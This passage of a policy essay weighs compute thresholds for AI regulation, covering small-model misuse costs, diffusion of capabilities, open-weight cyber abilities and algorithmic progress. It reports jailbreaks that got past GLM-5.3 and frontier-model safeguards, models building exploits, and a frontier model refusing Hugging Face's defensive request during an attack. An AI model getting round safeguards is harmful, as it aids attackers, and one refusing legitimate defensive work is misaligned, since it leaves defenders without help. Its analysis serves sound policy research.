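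Hooker's other main argument is that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She writes that researchers have shown scaling laws to hold only for loss, and that many of these laws rest on fewer than 100 data points because each point requires training a whole model. Code generation has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have improved erratically. Hooker thinks no government could explain why it set its compute threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and none has done so.

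Defenders of thresholds treat the same uncertainty as a reason to examine large models early. Hooker's point counts against any claim that danger begins at 10^25 FLOP, but much less against using that threshold to decide which models to test first.

She also questions the link between capability and risk. Two models with identical training compute get the same legal treatment even if only one has had safety training. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based on her essay, compares counting FLOP to judging an electrical hazard by wattage alone, regardless of whether the current feeds a refrigerator or a dangling live wire.

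### What later events bore out

Hooker was soon proved right about inference compute. Two months after her essay, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay by a longstanding sceptic of compute thresholds, judged that the Californian bill Newsom had just vetoed would have covered neither o1-preview nor the smaller o1-mini, although the bill was meant to regulate the next generation of frontier models.

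DeepSeek's R1 then became the critics' best-known example. Van der Geest (2025), in *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, cites it as proof that high performance does not require massive computing resources. Pre-training its base model took about a sixth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.

Fixed thresholds have also become outdated, as Hooker expected. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with more models added each year than the year before. Hooker had proposed a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover the top 5 to 10 per cent of each year's models, ranked on an index of several measures.

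Her expectations about architecture have been less accurate. She saw much evidence that the next significant gain in efficiency would require something entirely different from deep neural networks, but large gains have since come from models that are still deep neural networks. This hardly weakens her case, because compute became a less reliable guide even without the new architecture she expected.

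Dubach (2026) reports in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker restated her argument in a later paper, *On the slow death of scaling*, using the same Llama and Aya examples. Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 now make a stronger comparison because the gap between them is in training operations rather than parameters.

### Puri's small models

Hooker wrote mostly about general performance. In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Prateek Puri of RAND, an American policy research organisation, tries to connect small models to particular harms. Puri defines low-compute models by size, as those with fewer than 30 billion parameters. In practice, these models also fall below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, since a 30-billion-parameter model would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach it.

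Puri downloaded results for more than 5,000 open models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, which by then used harder tests than those behind Hooker's figures. Each model's score was its average on six tests of instruction-following, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. Puri dated each model by the first upload of its configuration file, since the leaderboard recorded only the date of testing. Puri then took all the models that had reached a given score by a given date and found the size that a quarter of them fell below.

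The model size needed to average 35% on the leaderboard's six tests fell about tenfold in a year. Puri accessed the sources in May 2025, so that year probably ended well before the paper appeared. The highest score was 52%, and Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned models to the tests. The trend is good evidence that small models quickly gain ordinary abilities, but none of the tests measured a dangerous ability.

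The second half of the study estimates what it would cost to run four kinds of harmful campaign, each based on a real case.

| Campaign | Real case | Scale simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent emails to a company's staff | Ubiquiti, a network equipment firm, lost over $46 million in 2015 | 2,500–25,000 messages |
| Political disinformation | 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 tweets on Brexit | 50,000–100,000 posts |
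| Voice-cloning fraud | A quarter of American adults in a McAfee survey had met an AI voice scam or knew someone who had | One spoken reply within 1–2 seconds |
| Fake nude images for extortion | Users downloaded the DeepNude app over 95,000 times in its first week | 75,000–150,000 images |

Puri broke each campaign into pieces of text, image and audio, and measured the operations and memory traffic that each piece required on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. Puri then added up these requirements and divided by the campaign's duration to get the speed of hardware an attacker would need. Since nobody knows exactly how long the messages would be or how large a model they would take, Puri repeated the calculation with many random values for both and widened the resulting range tenfold at each end.

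For every campaign, much of the estimated compute range fell within the capacity of one V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip. Ten V100s, which Puri says would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would cover even the highest estimates. The rule of two operations per parameter per token gives a similar result. A 30-billion-parameter model needs about 6 × 10^17 FLOP to write 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, or half an hour on one A100 at full speed.

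So computing power is no obstacle to these campaigns, but Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that small models are good enough for them. The best evidence in the paper is a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group and as persuasive as many larger models. For fraudulent emails, Puri relies on tests of Claude 3.5, a much more capable closed model, and notes that some small open models have since overtaken it in a ranking based on users' preferences. But a model that outranks Claude 3.5 on users' preferences may still be worse at deceiving people.

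### Why not lower the line?

Puri next asks whether governments could stop such campaigns by tightening limits on computing far enough. By Puri's calculations, five ordinary workloads each took more compute than any of the campaigns: object recognition for self-driving cars, prediction of protein structures, call-centre transcription, detection of fraudulent emails, and training a system that recommends advertisements.

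The paper's figures don't support so strong a statement. Its table lists a day of call-centre transcription at 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP, whereas the smallest disinformation campaign in the simulation takes about 10^16 by the usual formula. The estimate for email detection is also wrong, because 1,000 employees with 100 emails of 100 tokens each make 10 million tokens, not 800,000. But Puri's conclusion requires only that some legitimate and malicious uses take similar amounts of compute, and some clearly do. Predicting the structures of 559 proteins took 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP, as much as a large botnet, so a limit strict enough to stop the botnet would also stop the protein research.

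This is an argument against restricting the use of computers. The laws in Europe, California and New York count training operations, so a lower threshold would affect developers but not a call centre that merely runs a finished model. A threshold low enough to catch Puri's models would cover hundreds of developers, most of them harmless, and the people running the fraud would usually not be the developers who had filed the forms.

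### Fraud, discrimination and catastrophe

The harms in Puri's study are serious. The FBI put losses from fraudulent business emails at $2.9 billion in 2023. But a single incident would have to cause more than twenty times the losses of the Ubiquiti fraud to reach SB 53's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe, and criminals committed that fraud in 2015 without a language model. A small model makes such crimes cheaper to commit and more numerous, which adds considerably to the expected harm across all users but does little to increase the worst harm that one user can do.

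Political manipulation is harder to classify. The EU's Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks, and most people would consider a stolen national election a disaster. Puri says observers think the Brexit accounts influenced the result, but neither the number of posts nor their estimated cost shows how many votes they changed.

There is also reason to expect small models to do well at these tasks in particular. A fraudulent email only has to fool its reader, so once a model can write one that does, a better model adds little. Better models continue to help with an intrusion that fails at the first mistake. Results on persuasion therefore tell us little about hacking, and the tests that gave small models the software flaws found by Claude Mythos are much more relevant.

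Puri's only clearly catastrophic example is an attacker who uses AI to design a deadly pathogen with very little compute. The study does not test this scenario, and Puri notes elsewhere in the paper that such an attacker would still need a laboratory.

Van der Geest, who works for the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19, describes a different kind of harm, caused by a simple risk-scoring algorithm that the Dutch tax agency used to look for benefits fraud. The algorithm discriminated against minorities and poor families, and the wrongful accusations led to unjust debts, broken families and suicides. Regulators would never have identified this system by its training compute. The harm came from a state that acted on the scores, so the case supports rules on how institutions use AI of any size, but it is not evidence of what a small model could do for an attacker.

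### Spreading a training run across many sites

Governments have considered making data centres check the identity of customers who buy enough computing to train a large model. Hyperdimensional also argues that a developer could avoid the check by splitting the training run among several data centres and buying less than the limit from each.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways of training a model across several sites. In distributed training, one company coordinates its own sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many contributors lend their chips and no central body controls the process. Both usually keep a copy of the model at each site, train each copy on different data and combine the changes from time to time. Newer methods need as little as one five-hundredth of the usual communication between sites, so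 they can use ordinary internet connections. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1 in this way synchronised once every 38 minutes.

Splitting a training run across sites does not reduce the number of operations. If a developer divides 10^26 FLOP equally among four sites, each performs 2.5 × 10^25, but the model has still taken 10^26 to train. Kryś and colleagues write that low-communication training "does not imply that less of it is needed". They warn that authorities might fail to notice a large run, or find no single place to shut it down. A dangerous model from such a run would be an unreported high-compute model, so it would not be evidence about the danger of low-compute ones.

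Decentralised training runs were also small when Kryś and colleagues wrote. The largest they describe produced models of about 10 billion parameters, which did worse on benchmarks than others of their size. A model that small would need about 170 trillion training tokens to reach the European threshold. Hyperdimensional also expresses doubt that training will ever spread across millions of home computers.

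### An imperfect proxy, or equal danger?

Critics of compute thresholds may mean only that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, or they may make the stronger claim that low-compute models are as dangerous as the largest ones. People often present evidence for the weaker claim as if it established the stronger one.

Hooker holds the weak claim. She wants compute to be better defined and used as one measure in an index, and she grants that scale makes some problems worse, such as leaks of private training data. Cohere says its criticisms do not leave thresholds "entirely without merit", and van der Geest would keep FLOP as "one input among many". Hyperdimensional describes thresholds as a reasonable short-term way to identify the biggest companies' models.

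Puri comes closest to the strong claim, saying that low-compute systems are increasingly dangerous and that the rules for large models create "serious security holes". But Puri also says that limits on compute will help against threats that grow with scale, such as automated drone swarms and mass surveillance. Puri does not claim that a 30-billion-parameter model can do everything a frontier model can.

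Defenders of compute thresholds also accept the weak claim. Heim and Koessler call the thresholds "not perfect" and "one tool among many", and think it is a mistake to pit compute thresholds against capability thresholds, because regulators can use both. The two sides still disagree about how much a regulator can achieve with a poor proxy.

### Wrong about models, right about groups

A proxy can be wrong about many individual models and still identify the group most likely to be dangerous. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of 1,000 models are above the threshold, and that 10 of those 20 are dangerous, along with 10 of the 980 below. A model above the threshold is then about fifty times as likely to be dangerous as one below it, so a regulator with few staff should start with the models above it. But half of the dangerous models are below the threshold, so Hooker and Heim could both be right.

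Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured the capability of language models, but not their danger. They collected the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They used a regression to estimate how much of the differences in score came from compute, release date, developer and factors specific to each model. Ten times as much compute would raise a typical model's score from 50% to about 69%.

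Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation. Even within one company, after allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. This strongly supports Hooker. But training compute varied far more, with the 95th percentile 1,321 times the 5th. A 41-fold difference in efficiency can easily put a model ahead of one trained with slightly more compute, but it rarely puts a model from the bottom of the compute range ahead of one at the top.

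Compute explained 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best early model, and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best late one. The second figure may be too high. Mertens and colleagues say that the top models' compute grew almost 5,000-fold. If they measured that growth from Llama 2 70B, which took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, GPT-4.5 would have needed eight times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

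*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) looks at longer tasks. Like *Think Fast*, it measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, using figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. That length grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, as did training compute. Any two quantities that grow steadily over the same years will appear related, so this is weaker evidence than the regression. But the paper's model, unlike Hooker's argument, includes the fact that spending on compute also pays for the discovery of better algorithms. Large developers' spending on compute may therefore have produced some of the efficiency gains that later help small models.

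These results apply to dangerous abilities only to the extent that those abilities follow general performance. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on a test of competition mathematics, a narrower skill. Compute still explained about three-quarters of performance at the frontier, but the 41-fold difference in efficiency grew to 186-fold, and they suspect that some developers had deliberately trained their models for mathematics. A developer who did the same for hacking might make similar gains with little compute, which would make a compute threshold a worse guide to hacking ability than to general ability.

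## The view that danger reaches cheaper models after a delay

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) use a short economic model to explain why a dangerous ability that first appears in the largest models later reaches cheaper ones. Heim also co-wrote the main defences of compute thresholds, which contain little about this spread.

### Two effects of falling costs

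In the model, a developer spends i dollars on computing for a training run. The price of chips, f_h, determines how many operations b the money buys. The quality of the training methods, f_a, determines the performance p that those operations produce:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

Pilz and colleagues cite two rates of improvement: computing per dollar doubles every two years, and better algorithms halve the operations needed for a given result every nine months. At those rates, the cost of that result falls by a factor of about 3.6 each year, or 160 in four years. That roughly matches the record on one standard image test, where training a model to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

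As training costs fall, more developers can reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Each developer can also reach a higher level for the same money, which they call the performance effect. If a leading company that spends $100 million on each training run reaches some dangerous capability today, a smaller company that spends $10 million per run reaches it in about 22 months. By then the leader's $100 million buys what $1 billion would have bought at the start, so the leader may already have a second, more dangerous capability. Someone with $10,000 would need about seven years to reach the first one.

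Only part of this fall in cost affects laws that set thresholds by counting training operations. Cheaper chips lower the price of a run of 10^26 operations without changing the count. A capability drops below a legal threshold only when better methods reduce the number of operations needed to train a model that has it.

Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in general-purpose models trained with a lot of compute, and later in cheaper models. They make an exception for some specialised biological models. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, was trained with about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3. Developers with the most compute also have less of an advantage where better performance stops being useful, as it may for fraudulent emails.

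The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that every developer benefits equally from better methods, and that each can use only the models it trains itself. Pilz and colleagues then relax all three assumptions. Leading companies have raised their spending faster than others and keep more of their methods secret, which lengthens the delay. Open release greatly shortens it, because people who could never afford to train a model can download one that has already been trained.

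For most attackers, whatever their budgets, the delay ends when the first developer willing to publish its model's weights catches up, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model. Z.ai, which published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the delay in hacking ability at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. That figure measures the delay until open release. Because Z.ai has not disclosed how much compute GLM-5.2 took, the figure does not show how soon a capability can be reached with less than a given amount of training compute.

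### What defenders can do with the time

Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors the "critical period". A leading developer can use this period to test what its model does, warn the government and build defences with the model. Governments can restrict other things an attacker needs, for example by requiring companies that synthesise DNA to screen their orders. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, add that governments may sometimes want to lengthen this period by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute.

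Defenders cannot start preparing for a dangerous capability until somebody notices it. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers without rigorous tests may discover a danger only after the model is widely available, which would leave defenders no head start.

Software security offers an example of this delay. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated software exploits from start to finish without help. It gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judge that it has similarly strong abilities. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its caution was worthwhile.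 If its account is right, the defenders had four to five months before a comparable model was released.

After a flaw is found, somebody has to write, test and distribute a fix, and the owners of the affected machines have to install it. The 10,000 figure counts flaws found, so it is little help in estimating how many machines were safe by August.

Governments also used some of the delay badly. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, expected AI to accelerate cyber threats dramatically within months. Infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. The Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release its newer models. Restricting a model's release can keep a capability from attackers, but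 it also keeps it from defenders who haven't been approved for access.

### Whether the danger lasts

The same hacking ability becomes less useful as software becomes more secure. Suppose an open-weight model can find 100 exploitable flaws in a popular program, but a stronger closed model found 95 of them six months earlier and the program's maker has fixed those. An attacker using the open-weight model then has five flaws to use against people who installed the update, and all 100 to use against people who didn't.

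Publishing details of a flaw can also help attackers target people who are slow to update. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, by giving it public information about a recently disclosed flaw in the Chrome browser and another known flaw. The model produced a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. When exploits can be made this cheaply, waiting a few months to install updates is a serious weakness.

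In this kind of contest, harm depends less on the absolute capability of the attacker's model than on how far it is ahead of, or behind, the victim's defences. How advanced the best models are may matter little to a hospital that has no access to them and runs equipment it cannot easily update. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organisation, thinks this is overstated. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports his point that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue's argument works best for large online services, where one company can update everything at once. Papadatos is more convincing about hospitals and other institutions that each have to update their own systems.

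Defenders are in a weaker position in biology. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. The attacker's absolute ability matters most here. If a model can guide a person through the hardest steps of making a pathogen, the existence of a better model elsewhere does little to protect the public. Screening DNA orders would help because it blocks the attacker without requiring a cure. If no such barrier is in place when the capability spreads, the delay only postpones the danger.

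The same argument applies to loss of control. Even if a leading developer found that a model was uncontrollable and decided not to use it, falling costs would let more developers build such a model. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the chance of somebody eventually doing so would rise.

### What cannot be undone after release

Open release is permanent because the developer cannot delete the copies on other people's machines. AISI points out that the developer also permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or strengthen the safeguards. Some companies now publish separate filters that screen an open model's inputs and outputs. These help a business that wants to run the model responsibly, but an attacker has no reason to install one.

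Developers therefore have to apply any restraint before release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safety controls, after warning that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. That is long enough to catch an obvious mistake but far too short for most organisations to improve their defences.

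The safeguards on closed models fail too. The research organisation FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects, for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Next Web notes that a company can still repair a closed model after such a discovery. But if someone steals the weights, the effect is much the same as an open release, except that fewer people may have copies at first.

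### What GLM-5.2 refuses

Safeguards in an open-weight model are of some use even though users can remove them, because many people will not bother or will not know how. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with the model's built-in refusals intact, and the model refused most of 30 hacking requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. Publicly known jailbreaks did not help much, and the most effective one tended to make the answers less detailed.

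CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that required building an exploit for a known flaw over many steps. The tasks were not framed as openly malicious, and the model never refused. On sensitive biological questions, it answered more often and in more detail than the American models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese models. The biology test did not measure whether the answers were correct.

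In these tests, unlike in CAISI's capability tests, the American models ran with their public safeguards on. The GLM-5.2 results are a lower bound on misuse, because CAISI did not test the version a determined attacker would use, one with its refusals removed.

SaferAI's findings look worse. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark. At least for hacking, the two sets of results are compatible if GLM-5.2 refuses mainly when users state a harmful purpose, and not because of the task itself, in which case its safeguard stops only people who reveal what they are doing.

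The next version, GLM-5.3, did no better. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts using simple techniques, all of which failed against the safeguarded Claude models. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that GLM-5.3 also refused none of the offensive cybersecurity tasks in tests by the security company Irregular.

Strict refusals also hinder defenders. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during an attack on its systems in July after a commercial frontier model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). An estimate of the harm from open models should subtract the attacks they help stop, but nobody seems to have counted them.

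### A weaker open model against a stronger guarded one

Papadatos told TechCrunch that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". An example with invented numbers shows how this could be true. Suppose a frontier model raises an attacker's chance of success by 10 percentage points, but only 5% of would-be attackers get past its safeguards. The average gain across all would-be attackers is then 0.5 points. If all of them can use an open model that adds only 2 points, the average gain is 2 points.

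The result reverses if the attack includes a step that only the frontier model can complete, and an attacker who fails at that step achieves nothing. The open model then adds zero points, no matter how many people use it, while the frontier model still adds 0.5.

Attackers who can't get past the frontier model's safeguards can use the open model instead, so treating the two as alternatives is a simplification. If both are available, the average gain is 2.4 points, with 0.5 coming from the 5% who use the frontier model and 1.9 from everyone else. The frontier model adds only 0.4 points to the gain from the open model alone. The attackers who get past safeguards are also unlikely to be typical. They may be the most skilled, who need less help but can do more damage with it.

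The delay matters most when the open model catches up. If a later open model adds the full 10 points and everyone can use it, the average gain is 10 points, twenty times the gain from the guarded frontier model. Defences built in the meantime would have to remove 95% of that gain to return the danger to its level when only the frontier model had the capability. That is plausible for a specific software flaw that almost everyone has patched, but much less plausible for a general ability to find new flaws or for help with a pathogen.

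Tests of exploit-building in July 2026 showed a threshold of this kind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks that gives credit for partial progress. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code they like on the target. The most capable models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. The article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* treats Kimi K3's failure to reach this outcome as a sign that the alarm over open-weight models may be greater than the threat warrants.

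An open-weight model, GLM-5.3, seems to have crossed the threshold about a month after Kimi K3 fell short of it. In Anthropic's own tests on ExploitBench, which Kumari reports, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. These counts are not directly comparable with the government results, since the testers may have set up the benchmark differently. A threshold effect can make weaker models harmless for a particular attack, but only until one of them crosses the threshold.

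### If models below the legal line become dangerous

Pilz and colleagues mostly ask how to use the delay to prepare. Peter Barnett asks in *The Closing Window* (August 2026) how long governments will still be able to restrict AI development if they decide they must. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

He considers an international agreement that bans training above a set amount of compute, gathers all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restricts research that would make the limit ineffective. People could keep using existing models, which he assumes are not catastrophically dangerous. The plan works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters to train and any model that someone can train below the limit is safe.

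If the second condition fails, governments have to lower the limit, monitor smaller clusters and inspect many more places. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, the compute needed would fall from 10^26 operations to 10^25 in about two years, and at the fastest in about seven months. He thinks controlling AI by restricting compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

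Once a dangerous model exists, restricting training is no longer enough. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. Governments would then have to monitor what people do with small clusters, or check that those clusters run only approved models. Even if the developer deleted the model, it could not prove to a rival state that no copies remained, because training leaves many copies on different chips and the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Barnett therefore considers the development of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, even if nobody releases it.

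This argument is conditional and does not show that any model below today's legal thresholds is catastrophically dangerous. Barnett also defines "catastrophically dangerous" very broadly, to include models that could substantially help develop a dangerous successor or that someone could modify to do so. Under that definition, the limit might have to be far below the level at which a model could itself cause a disaster, and governments would find such a limit harder to justify to companies and the public.

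Under Barnett's plan, if governments stop the largest training runs but fail to stop improvements in method, smaller developers will continue to catch up while the leaders stand still, and defenders will lose the advantage of having a better model. Pilz and colleagues similarly expect voluntary pauses to work only while few developers have the capability in question. Barnett would restrict research to keep smaller developers from catching up, although he accepts that such restrictions would be difficult to enforce and verify. He also sees no clear sign by which governments could recognize that it had become too late, so he recommends that they start tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them now.

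## How much training compute a given capability needs

Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. How long his proposed limit on training runs could work depends on this rate. Researchers call the reduction algorithmic progress, although much of it probably comes from better training data. The estimates differ partly because there is little evidence and partly because they measure different things.

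### Three estimates

The best-known figure, about 3x a year, comes from text prediction. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 by how well they predicted passages from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. They started from a scaling law with separate terms for parameters (N) and training tokens (D):

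L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

They then treated each later model as if it had more parameters and data than it did, by factors that grew exponentially over time. The best-fitting growth rates imply that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, or 1.8 to 5.3 across the interval. The estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out what developers have learned about training models to reason and use tools.

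Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test results instead. Models soon get nearly everything right on any one test, so the researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They placed models and tests on one scale, on which a model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals the model's capability. Epoch AI's capability index uses the same method. They then assumed that

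capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the capability that extra compute buys and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

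Each family has only four models, and the estimates differ between families. Llama 2 implies progress from better methods of about 4x a year, and Llama 3.1 implies about 20x. The estimate is higher when extra compute adds little capability, because better methods must then explain more of the improvement. The full range is from 1x, meaning no progress, to 50x.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at MIRI, Barnett's institute. The paper uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used tests. For each of a series of score levels, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year on an average weighted by the author's judgement.

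Individual lines ranged from 2x to almost 30,000x a year, which is a good reason not to take either summary figure literally. The author instead gives a personal estimate of 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

### Catching up and moving ahead

The MIRI post measures catch-up, meaning how soon developers can match an existing capability with less compute. This differs from how fast the leaders' own methods improve, because a follower already knows that the capability is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. Catch-up is the better measure for judging whether low-compute models will become dangerous, so 3x a year is probably too low an estimate for this purpose.

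In the discussion under *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, one commenter argued that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, because their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The author removed both models and got estimates of 44× and 16×, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Other objections remain, including that developers may tune newer models to the tests, that test questions leak into training data, and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use.

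The same commenter, who thought the post's method unreliable, still forecast a large drop in the compute needed. DeepSeek used 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to reach a given score in September 2025, and the commenter expected the same score to take only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP a year later, almost thirteen times less.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who was lead author on the 2024 and 2025 papers, surveyed estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. The published estimates for pre-training ranged from 1.1x to 300x a year, including their error bars. His own guess, which includes post-training, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. As a simple check, he notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which implies 2x to 5x a year.

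The lower figures also have some support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists the eight-month halving time alongside Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's guess of about 4x a year and an estimate of about 3x based on the falling prices of open models.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the level of performance that researchers choose as a target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes progress look slow, because early models could have reached it with modestly more compute. An early model might have needed an impossible amount of compute to reach a hard target, so researchers attribute nearly all of the improvement to better methods.

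### From 5 × 10^26 FLOP to 10^25

Suppose a model trained with C0 operations is the first to have some capability, and the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year. The time until C1 operations are enough is

t = ln(C0/C1) / ln(r)

Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, 5 × 10^26, is a convenient starting point. Reaching the European threshold of 10^25 requires a fiftyfold fall.

| Fall in compute needed per year | Estimate | Years to 10^26 | Years to 10^25 | Years to 10^24 |
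|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 16x | MIRI, median | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted average | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

These times are based on the assumptions that r stays constant and is the same for large and small training runs, that the first model used its compute about as well as anyone could at the time, and that other developers learn the better methods. Another assumption is that the compute needed for the dangerous capability falls at the same rate as the compute needed for a given general test score. This is the least certain assumption, because a developer can train directly for a narrow skill or neglect it.

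A rate calculated from one pair of models can be badly wrong. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 about half a year later using about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, 1/86 of Grok 4's training compute. At a constant rate, the compute needed would fall more than 7,000-fold a year. It is far more likely that Grok 4 was trained inefficiently or that the estimate of its compute is too high. When a capability first appears in an inefficiently trained model, the compute needed for it can drop below a legal threshold much sooner than the table suggests.

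### Whether smaller training runs get the same gains

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the assumption that better methods help large and small training runs equally. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 and measured how much each one reduced the compute needed. Together, the innovations reduced it by less than a factor of 10. Even with published estimates added for improvements they did not test, the total was below a factor of 100, whereas the 2024 paper's rate implies a factor of about 22,000 over the same period.

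They attribute most of the missing gain to two changes that help more as training runs grow. One was replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. The other was a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. They extrapolate to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, and get a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1x a year. GPT-4, released that year, used over a thousand times as much compute as that typical model.

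Gains from algorithmic progress do seem to be smaller at small scale, and Gundlach and colleagues conclude that this progress has benefited the biggest developers most. But their Transformers had at most 29 million parameters, and they describe gains at around 10^16 FLOP. A company that trains with 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, uses a billion times as much compute, so it is not small by that standard. Ho also criticises an earlier version of the study for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

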